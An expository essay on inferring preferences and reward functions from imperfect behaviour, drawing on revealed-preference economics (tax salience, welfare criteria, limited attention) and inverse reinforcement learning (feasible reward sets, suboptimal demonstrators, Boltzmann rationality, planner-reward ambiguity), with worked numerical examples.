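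Even after plug-in estimation, the analyst has to report sampling error separately from the range that would remain with unlimited data. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) do this for the share of households that a price change leaves better or worse off. The exact distribution of purchases would determine only a range for that share. In Canadian and British spending data, the estimated range was almost always less than ten percentage points wide. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues also developed a method for adding confidence intervals to account for the limited sample.

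## Inferring a reward function from imperfect behaviour over time

So far, what the shopper bought one week hasn't changed what they could buy the next. A driver's choices are linked, because each turn determines which roads are available afterwards. A driver may also accept a long detour to reach something better later, so an analyst can't judge a turn by its immediate result alone.

Computer scientists describe such problems in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. A state is the situation a person is in, such as a position on the road, and an action is something they can do there. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the person wants the highest total reward over time.

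Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a person's reward function from their behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the inverse problem for people who behave optimally.

### A drive to the beach

Suppose a driver can stay at home or drive to the beach and remain there. The drive takes one period, and a reward counts 90% as much if it comes one period later. A driver who goes to the beach gets the reward for the drive once, then the reward for the beach in every later period. After discounting, the drive makes up 10% of the total weight and the beach 90%. These shares are the policy's occupancy measure, which gives the weight of each action in each state.

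If the driver goes and the choice is optimal, then

*0.1 × (reward for the drive) + 0.9 × (reward for the beach) ≥ (reward for home)*.

The driver may have wanted to reach the beach, or may just enjoy driving, since rewards of 0.95 for the drive, 0.05 for home and 0 for the beach also satisfy the inequality.

Ng and Russell derived inequalities of this kind for any problem with finitely many states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* compares them to Afriat's because both are lists of linear conditions on unknown values. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions explains the same behaviour. Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore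 chose one reward function from the set, preferring those with small rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from the next best.

We can learn more about a driver's preferences by observing them under different road conditions, just as we can learn more about a shopper's by observing them at different prices. Suppose a driver discounts rewards by 10% per period and places no value on the drive itself. If they go to the beach when the drive takes one period, home is worth at most 90% as much to them as the beach. If roadworks lengthen the drive to five periods and they stay at home, home is worth at least 59% as much (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing which environments to show a demonstrator. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives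 they tested to learn a reward function that worked equally well.

### The feasible reward set

Later researchers have kept the whole set of reward functions instead of choosing one. The feasible reward set consists of all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or within a stated distance of optimal. Write *r* for the list of rewards, *d* for the demonstrator's occupancy measure and *r·d* for the average discounted reward the demonstrator gets. The behaviour is optimal if, for every occupancy measure *d′* that some policy could produce,

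*r·d ≥ r·d′*.

If the demonstrator is known only to be within ε of optimal, the condition becomes

*r·d ≥ r·d′ − ε*.

This is ε-rationalisation with policies in place of bundles and rewards in place of utility. The set is convex, as before, and the analyst can again use linear programs to find sharp bounds on how much better one policy is than another.

But this inequality has no prices, whereas the shopper's included the cost of each bundle and so measured utility in dollars. As with utility that only ranks bundles, an ε of 0.1 means nothing until the analyst fixes a scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all actions in all states.

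Even then, equal rewards always remain feasible, because they make every policy equally good. This has two consequences that the shopper's data did not:

- The smallest error that fits the data is always zero, however contradictory the demonstrations are. The analyst can't use it to detect a bad assumption.
- The range for the difference between any two policies always includes zero. The food bank could conclude that 10 kilograms of rice were worth at least $8 more than 4, but the feasible set alone can never prove that one policy is strictly better than another.

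*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also defines a feasible set for a demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range. A positive lower limit on the shortfall excludes equal rewards, since nobody can fall short when every action is equally good. However, the analyst must know that the demonstrator made a mistake to use such a limit.

### Two demonstrators and three actions

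In the simplest case, demonstrators make a single choice between actions A, B and C, whose rewards are non-negative and sum to one. The first demonstrator always picks A and is within 0.1 of optimal, so the reward for B or C can exceed the reward for A by at most 0.1. The second always picks B and is within 0.3 of optimal.

| Demonstrators | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A, within 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
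| The same, and one who picks B, within 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.65 | −0.3 to 0.55 |

With only the first demonstrator, A could have all the reward, which puts A − C at 1. The second demonstrator rules this out because B would be 1 worse than A, more than the 0.3 allowed. A − C is now largest when C gets nothing and A and B split the reward with a gap of 0.3, which gives A 0.65 and B 0.35.

So a worse demonstrator can still be informative. Someone who picks B and loses little by it shows that B can't be much worse than A, which leaves less reward for A. But C, which neither person picked, could still be the best action, since rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for A, B and C satisfy both constraints.

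### Adding weaker drivers to an expert

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies what an analyst can learn by adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one. In its example, a racing team has records of professionals, test drivers and young drivers in training. The team knows that the professionals drive optimally, and it knows an upper limit on how far each of the other drivers falls short from every starting state.

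In the three-action case, if the first demonstrator is optimal, the lower limits on A − B and A − C rise from −0.1 to zero. The upper limits stay at 0.3 and 0.65. The professional's behaviour shows which action is best, and the test driver's behaviour limits how much better it can be than the others.

Poiani and colleagues show that another driver helps narrow down the reward function only if that driver sometimes does something the professional never does. The driver's allowed shortfall must also be small enough to rule out some reward functions.

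How much the analyst learns also depends on how often the driver does something different. Suppose a test driver picks B 10% of the time and A otherwise, and loses at most 0.03 on average. A can then be up to 0.3 better than B, because 10% of 0.3 is 0.03. In longer problems, the analyst divides the allowed shortfall by how often the driver takes the action, counting repeated visits to the state and discounting later ones, so rarer mistakes can be more serious.

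Rare actions are also harder to measure. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can rise as the imperfect drivers take some actions less often. Adding drivers narrows the set of reward functions that would remain with unlimited data, but the analyst may need many more records to estimate that set.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the minimum number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows roughly with the square of the number of states when there are many. Lazzati and colleagues show that no method can learn the set efficiently in very large problems without further assumptions. They suggest calculating how far the demonstrator falls short under one reward function at a time. An analyst can then see how large ε would have to be for that reward function to fit.

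### Learning without an expert

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. Each person *k* has an occupancy measure *dₖ* and a declared error *εₖ*, and the feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy everyone's constraint at once. To find them, the analyst gives each state a value *v*, which must satisfy

*v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (the expected v of the next state)* for every state *s* and action *a*,

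*(1 − γ) × (the average v at the start) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ* for every demonstrator *k*.

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which was 0.9 for the drive to the beach. The first condition makes *v* at least as high as the value any policy could achieve from that state. The second keeps the value each demonstrator achieves within the declared error of *v*. Both conditions are linear in *r* and *v*, so a linear program can search the set.

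A new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared error is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward function still in the set. In the three-action case, a third demonstrator who always picks C could fall short by as much as 0.65, so a declared error of 0.6 would remove some reward functions, but 0.7 would remove none. A second demonstrator who picks A would shrink the set only if their declared error was below the existing 0.1.

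Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, though it can miss cases where the set shrinks. The set must shrink if the declared error is below a certain threshold. This threshold is the share of the new person's behaviour that nobody has shown before, divided by the number of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visited. For the person who always picks C, the threshold is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. In a problem where the earlier demonstrators visited 400 pairs, it would be at most 0.0025.

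#### When the set contains only good reward functions

A smaller set of reward functions can still favour the wrong behaviour, so Kim and colleagues measure how much the truly best policy could lose under any reward function left in the set. They call this the gap and prove two upper limits on it. Both limits assume that the declared errors are large enough to keep the true reward functions in the set.

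The first theorem applies when some demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves almost optimally. The gap is at most the declared error plus the distance between that behaviour and the best policy. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. For example, suppose A is truly best and someone picks A 95% of the time and B 5%. The distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so with a declared error of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2.

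The second theorem doesn't require anyone to act close to optimally. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 0.65, 0.35 and zero, the person who always picks B falls short of the best action by 0.3, exactly the declared limit. False rewards of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55 would make C the best action, widen A's lead over B from 0.3 to 0.35, and put B 0.5 below C. The person who picks B would then exceed the limit, so the analyst can reject these rewards even though that person never picked the best action.

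The theorem generalises this argument to false reward functions that increase the best policy's lead over a demonstrator whose actual error is already close to the declared error. If every reward function under which the best policy loses more than *δ* can be rejected in this way, the gap is at most *δ*. Declared errors that are much larger than the actual ones therefore weaken the result.

The condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose the best policy always picks A. A reward function that rewards only B gives this policy nothing, so it can't increase the policy's lead over any other, and this argument can't rule it out. The same holds in any problem for a reward function that rewards only behaviour the best policy never shows. The theorem can therefore guarantee a gap of *δ* only if no policy could get more than *δ* in reward from such behaviour.

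### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid, where the demonstrators tried to reach one corner. The grid had 20 portals that each moved the user to another square. In the first case, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on, until the twentieth knew about all of them and behaved optimally. In the second case, each demonstrator knew about a different portal and ignored the rest.

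They compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), which fits one reward function to everyone's behaviour by assuming people make random errors. The table shows how far the best policy fell short under the recovered reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
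| Increasing knowledge, MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, no demonstrator knew more than one portal. MaxEnt barely improved as demonstrators were added, because nearly everyone did the wrong thing at each portal and the method treated the common behaviour as the preferred one.

The second theorem can't guarantee a gap as small as 0.043 on this grid, although Kim and colleagues say it predicts the improvement from 0.389 to 0.043. The best policy never waits in a central square, but a policy that went there and waited would score about 0.61 under a reward function that rewarded only waiting there. The smallest gap the theorem could guarantee is therefore about 0.61.

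The rule for choosing a reward function probably explains much of the result. Giving every action the same reward always satisfies the constraints, so Kim and colleagues select the reward function that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy known to be bad. In the three-action case, with random choice as the baseline, this rule gives C no reward, which amounts to assuming that an action nobody took is worthless. A − C is then between 0.45 and 0.65, although the constraints alone allowed values as low as −0.1.

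The choice of baseline mattered even more in the second experiment, which used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks were arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. It averaged 0.702, against 0.323 for MaxEnt and 0.5 for guessing.

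The baseline in this experiment wrote "unknown" for every tool. At each step, one demonstrator in five named the right tool and the other four also wrote "unknown". Subtracting the baseline from the average demonstrator therefore leaves a positive weight on the right tool and a negative one on "unknown". The baseline in effect gave the method information that MaxEnt lacked about which part of the behaviour was wrong.

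#### Where the declared errors come from

Both experiments used a declared error of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals. They don't show how well the method works when the declared errors differ between people or are wrong.

An allowed error of 0.1 is also large compared with the rewards. The grid has 400 squares and five actions, so the average reward is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Any reward function that assigns at most 0.1 to every state-action pair satisfies every constraint, whatever the demonstrators do, because no demonstrator can fall short of the optimum by more than the highest reward.

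Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people's error levels may be unknown. They suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while monitoring performance on separate data. Monitoring performance requires some other way to recognise good behaviour. The analyst can't detect a limit that is too tight from the demonstrations alone, because equal rewards satisfy any limit. If the true rewards for A, B and C were 0.75, 0.25 and zero, the person who picks B would fall short by 0.5. A limit of 0.3 would exclude these true rewards and still leave a feasible set.

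Comparisons between demonstrators can help check the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst knows that one person did better than another by at least some amount, this adds a linear constraint that equal rewards can't satisfy. Enough of these constraints could rule out every reward function, which would mean that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### What a model of random errors adds

Most reward learning doesn't use declared limits. It assumes a formula for how often people make mistakes of each size. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard choice is the Boltzmann model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to

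*exp(βR(a))*,

where *R(a)* is the reward and *β* is the rationality parameter. When *β* is zero, people choose at random, and as it rises they pick the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose someone picks A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives exp(*β*(*R*(A) − *R*(B))) = 3.5, so the gap between their rewards is ln(3.5)/*β*. The other gaps follow in the same way.

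| Rationality parameter | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 0.69 |
| *β* = 2 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The analyst gets an exact number for each gap instead of a range, but can't tell from the choice shares which row is right. Doubling *β* and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so more observations of the same choice wouldn't help.

The formula also gives the relative sizes of the gaps. In both rows, A's lead over B is 64% of its lead over C. That ratio depends on the assumption that people make worse mistakes exponentially less often. If this person always meant to pick A but pressed the wrong button 30% of the time, the same shares would not show how much worse B and C are.

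If the analyst instead assumes only that the person's average shortfall is at most 0.1 and that rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the same shares put A − B anywhere from −0.14 to 0.5. They therefore don't establish that A is better than B, although the person picked A more than three times as often as B.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a similar contrast for people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the person's average shortfall disappears over time. An observer can then learn to choose well on the person's behalf, but no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards. Next they assume that the person follows the Boltzmann model with a known *β* and increasingly accurate beliefs. The frequencies of the person's choices then reveal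 the rewards, once the observer fixes the sum of the rewards. The assumption about errors makes the rewards measurable, since the observer sees only the person's actions in both cases.

Even a correct Boltzmann model leaves some ambiguity when choices unfold over time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a given *β*, two kinds of change to the rewards leave the behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number and adds to the reward for each move the discounted number of the new state minus the number of the old one. For the driver, a bonus for arriving at the beach could be offset by a penalty for staying there. The other kind moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves more ambiguity, because any change that keeps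 the same actions optimal fits equally well, whereas under the Boltzmann model the frequency of each mistake reveals something about how much reward it loses.

Researchers have to choose *β* before they can use this information. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, they usually treat it as a fixed number. Villin and colleagues assume they know *β*, and show that a wrong value adds an error to their guarantees. The error is proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model.

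*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests wrong values of *β* on small grids, with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating their rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it. The choice of *β* may also have affected the comparison between MaxEnt and the feasible set. Kim and colleagues set *β* to 1 for MaxEnt and required the rewards to sum to one. With these settings, one action in a single choice can be at most about 2.7 times as likely as another, but each demonstrator on the grid always took the same action in a given square. Rewards accumulate over a longer journey, so the differences can be larger, but a higher *β* might still have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

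## Consistent mistakes that the data cannot reveal

A limit on people's losses and a rationality parameter are both assumptions about how people err. Contradictions in a shopper's records are the analyst's main warning that such an assumption is too strict, but a shopper who makes the same mistake every time may never produce a contradiction.

### A tax the shopper ignores

Suppose a shopper with *x* litres of juice values more of it at 10 − *x* dollars per litre. The shop adds a 10% tax at the till, but the shopper ignores it and buys until more juice is worth only the shelf price per litre.

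| Shelf price | Price with tax | Litres bought | Best quantity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.40 | 6 | 5.6 | 8 cents |
| $3.50 | $3.85 | 6.5 | 6.15 | 6 cents |
| $3.00 | $3.30 | 7 | 6.7 | 4.5 cents |
| $2.50 | $2.75 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 3 cents |
| $2.00 | $2.20 | 8 | 7.8 | 2 cents |

In the first row, the shopper buys 0.4 litres too much juice. The first of the extra juice is worth its price and the last is worth 40 cents a litre less, so the loss is ½ × 0.4 × $0.40, or 8 cents.

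An analyst with the receipts sees the prices including tax. The shopper always buys less when the price is higher, so ε* is zero. To value the seventh and eighth litres together, the analyst divides the increase from 6 to 8 litres into half-litre steps. Valuing each step at the price per litre the shopper paid when buying the smaller quantity gives an upper bound of $7.15. Using the price paid when buying the larger quantity gives a lower bound of $6.05. The two litres are actually worth $6 to the shopper, which is below the lower bound.

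More purchases make the problem worse.

| Purchases, evenly spaced from 6 to 8 litres | Range for *u*(8) − *u*(6) with no error |
|---|---|
| 2 | $4.40 to $8.80 |
| 3 | $5.50 to $7.70 |
| 5 | $6.05 to $7.15 |
| 9 | $6.33 to $6.88 |

With two or three purchases, the range is wide enough to include the true value. As purchases accumulate, the range narrows toward $6.60. Someone who valued juice 10% more and never made a mistake would buy the same quantities, so an analyst can't use receipts to tell the two shoppers apart while the tax stays at 10%.

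If the analyst allows an error of 8 cents, which is the shopper's largest true loss, the range from five purchases becomes $5.73 to $7.47 and includes $6 again. But ε* is only a lower limit on the true error, and here it is zero, so it gives the analyst no reason to allow any error. The analyst could instead use the shelf prices, which put the value between $5.50 and $6.50. Those prices also fit with an ε* of zero, so the fit doesn't show which set of prices to use.

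Allen and Rehbeck distinguish their method from approaches in which people choose consistently but their choices don't reveal their true utility. Their method uses only prices and quantities, not the conditions that may have affected people's choices, such as what the price tags showed.

### When the shop displays the full price

A change in those conditions can expose the mistake. Suppose that one week the shelf tag shows the full price, $4.20, and the shopper buys 5.8 litres, the best quantity. The same shopper bought 6 litres when the full price was $4.40 and the tag left out the tax. The shopper bought less at a lower price, so the two purchases conflict and ε* rises to 2 cents.

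Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment like this at a supermarket in northern California, where the till added a sales tax of 7.375%. For three weeks in 2006, they attached tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories. Sales fell by 7.6% relative to other products and two similar shops. A price rise as large as the tax would have cut sales by nearly 12%, so without the tags, customers responded to the tax only about a third as much as to the price.

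The new tags may have put some customers off for other reasons, but Chetty and colleagues found a similar pattern in US beer consumption from 1970 to 2003. People drank about 0.9% less beer when an excise tax, which is included in the shelf price, raised its price by 1%, but about 0.2% less when a sales tax added at the till raised it by the same amount. Part of that gap arises because the sales tax also raises the prices of other goods, but most of it remained after they corrected for this. The difference persisted over three years.

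In a survey, the median shopper knew whether the tax applied for seven products out of eight, so ignorance of the tax doesn't explain the results. People can know about a cost and still leave it out of their decisions year after year. The juice shopper is an extreme case, since real customers respond to some of the tax. If the juice shopper responded to a third of it, the range would still close in on a value that is too high, about $6.40 instead of $6.60.

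### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The juice purchases have at least two explanations. Either the shopper ignores the tax and has the utility function *u*, or the shopper chooses perfectly and has the utility function 1.1*u*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, including all their biases. The pair fits the person's policy *π* if

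*p(R) = π*.

Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce *π* whatever the reward function is. For example, the juice shopper might hate juice but have a planner that always leads them to buy it.

The ambiguity Ng and Russell described remains even when the analyst knows that the person behaves optimally, but observing the person in more environments can reduce it. More observations would not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's case, because they assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the reward function could still be anything. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists and computer scientists both usually avoid this problem by assuming that people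 maximise expected reward.

Because of this ignorance, someone acting on the person's behalf may choose a policy that is far from the best one. Suppose a reward function and its negative both fit the person's behaviour. Under the first, the possible policies score from 0 to 100, and an adviser picks one that scores 70. If that reward function is right, the adviser loses 30 compared with the best policy. If its negative is right, the best policy is the one that scored 0, and the adviser loses 70. The two losses add up to 100 whichever policy the adviser picks, so at least one of them must be 50 or more, which is at least half of the worst possible loss.

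### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Perhaps an analyst could do the same here, since a planner that buys juice for someone who hates it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They then construct three degenerate planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

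| How the person plans | What the person wants | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same things whatever they want | Nothing, because every action has a reward of 0 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | 1 |

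Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce that policy and cannot be much simpler than it. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

A realistic pair contains more information than a degenerate one because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, which can't be determined from the behaviour. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of such effects for every product. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over the realistic one.

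This last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person. Complexity also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic pair was very short, but designing it would require already knowing that pair.

Whether or not the conjecture is true, if a planner and reward function fit a person's choices, their negatives fit too. The negatives describe a person who wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Reversing both takes only a few lines of code, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Even if the analyst found the realistic pair, they couldn't use simplicity to tell whether the person wanted the outcomes or wanted to avoid them.

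### What a cap on mistakes rules out

A cap of ε avoids the first theorem because it rules out any reward function under which the person's behaviour falls short by more than ε. In the table above, any cap below 1 excludes the third pair, but no cap can exclude the first two, because under them the person never makes a mistake. If the scale of the rewards isn't fixed, the analyst can bring the third pair back within the cap by dividing all its rewards by 100.

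For the juice shopper, money fixes the scale of utility. If juice were worth nothing to them, the first purchase would have wasted the whole $26.40, so any cap below that amount rules this out. Quasilinear utility also assumes that the shopper prefers more money to less, which excludes the complete reversal, where the shopper wants less juice and less money. These are substantial gains over the general case, but they come partly from an assumption about what the shopper wants, not just from the cap.

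The cap can't exclude the perfect chooser with utility 1.1*u*, because it only rules out explanations that involve too much error.

A cap assumes something about the planner, that the shopper's choices come within ε of achieving whatever the shopper wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't come from observation alone. They argue that people must rely on shared assumptions like this when they agree about what others want and where others are going wrong.

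This is a weaker assumption than most, because the cap covers a shopper who always ignores the tax as well as one who misreads prices at random. But larger biases need much larger caps. If the shopper ignored a 50% charge instead of a 10% tax, the largest loss would be $2, which is 25 times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the charge. The choices would still be perfectly consistent, and the inferred value of the two litres would be between $8.25 and $9.75. A $2 cap would widen this range to between $4 and $14, which includes the true value of $6 but is too wide to support many decisions.

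### Learning the mistake from other evidence

To do better, an analyst needs information about how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want money and think, from the cards on the table, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst might tell them apart by checking whether the code calls when it estimates that she will win or lose. This works only if the analyst knows what the variables in the code stand for, and doing the same for a human brain is much harder.

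Another option is to study behaviour in tasks where the analyst already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it can predict rewards without a theory of how people plan. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

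For the juice shopper, a researcher could run an experiment that paid known amounts for each token bought and charged a fee at the end. If people ignored the fee, the researcher could correct for the same mistake in their shopping. But the method works only if people behave the same way in training as they do later, and the experiment with supermarket customers gives reason to doubt that they do.

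Assuming the wrong theory of behaviour can be worse than a 10% error. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small mistake in the theory can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. The juice example is milder because the shopper misjudges only the price, and money fixes the scale.

### Keeping only the comparisons that always hold

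Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid a theory of mistakes altogether. They describe each choice by the options available and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but shouldn't affect how an official judges the outcome. Examples include the order of the options and whether a price tag includes tax. Their criterion is

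*x P\* y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any condition.

When a person's choices conflict between conditions, the criterion leaves the options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that its rankings never form a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. They also prove that if someone picks an option from a set under any condition that counts, the criterion ranks no other option in that set above it. Every other criterion with this property leaves at least as many options unranked.

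Suppose the analyst can observe the juice shopper's choices with and without tax on the tags. The shopper is offered two more litres, on top of 6, for a single charge that includes tax. They accept any charge below $6 if the tag shows it in full, and any charge below $6.60 if the tag hides the tax. Under both conditions, then, they accept below $6 and refuse above $6.60. Between those amounts their choices conflict, and the criterion does not determine whether the offer is worth taking. But if every record came from a shop that hid the tax, the choices would not conflict, and an analyst using the criterion would wrongly value the two litres at $6.60.

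To narrow the unranked range, the analyst has to exclude some choices as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel propose doing this when evidence other than choices shows that people misunderstood their options. They define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding the options and contradicts when they understand them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know where the traffic comes from, and their other choices show that they don't want to be run over.

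Chetty and colleagues had this kind of evidence for taxes. They showed students photographs of shelves and asked for the total bill for two products. When the tags left out the tax, 18% came within 25 cents of the correct amount, compared with 75% when the tags included it. This supports the assumption Chetty and colleagues use to calculate welfare, that purchases are optimal when the displayed price includes the tax. Under the same assumption, the analyst would value the two litres of juice at exactly $6.

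Other conflicts are harder to settle. Someone may plan on Monday to eat fruit on Friday and then choose cake when Friday comes. One could argue that Monday's choice is free from temptation, or that the person appreciates the cake only on Friday. Asking them which choice they would rather follow doesn't help because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, the answer is just another choice made at a particular time.

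### Specifying the mistake

The criterion can also infer the wrong preference when people overlook options. A shopper who never notices the juice on the bottom shelf never chooses it, so the criterion ranks everything they do buy above it. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) cites a proof by Masatlioglu and colleagues that this error can occur in a model of limited attention.

Patel's alternative is to specify exactly how attention fails. People choose between a product and a free alternative, but each person considers the product only if its price is below a personal threshold. Patel assumes that:

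- everyone has the same income and preferences, so they differ only in their thresholds;
- everyone notices free goods;
- at every price, some people are still paying full attention;
- the analyst sees what share of people buy at every price from the original one up to their whole income.

Under these assumptions, the lowest price at which nobody buys equals what the product is worth to everyone, because the last people to stop buying were paying attention and stopped when the price reached that worth. The analyst can then calculate the distribution of losses from a price rise. People who never bought the product lose nothing, and those who keep buying lose the increase in price. Those who stop buying lose the difference between what the product is worth and its original price. If nobody pays full attention at high prices, the calculated loss for those who stop buying is only a lower bound,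 because even the last buyers may have stopped too soon.

The same purchases also fit a model in which everyone pays attention but tastes differ. Patel proves that the attention model can explain any data that fit the standard quasilinear version of the varied-tastes model. In Patel's example, the share of people who buy at a price of *p* dollars is 1 − *p*/3, and the price rises from $1 to $2.

| | Share of people | Loss if only tastes differ | Loss if only attention differs |
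|---|---|---|---|
| Never bought | One third | $0 | $0 |
| Stop buying | One third | Between $0 and $1 | At least $2 |
| Keep buying | One third | $1 | $1 |

If tastes differ, the people who stop buying valued the product at between $1 and $2, so they lose little by going without. If attention differs, they valued it at $3 or more like everyone else and stopped only because they no longer considered it. The average loss across the population is 50 cents in the first case and at least $1 in the second. Patel proves that when both models fit the data, the attention model never implies smaller losses than the model of varied tastes.

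The method depends mostly on the assumption that consumers have identical preferences. Patel accepts that real consumers probably differ in both tastes and attention, and that choices alone will rarely separate the two. Some outside evidence supports price thresholds, including survey experiments in which high prices affected which smartphones half of the students considered. But it doesn't show that the students all had the same preferences among the phones. The method also judges one person's loss partly from what other people bought, which Patel considers a philosophical weakness. Patel recommends checking the results against experiments where possible, since these can show what the same person chooses when paying attention.
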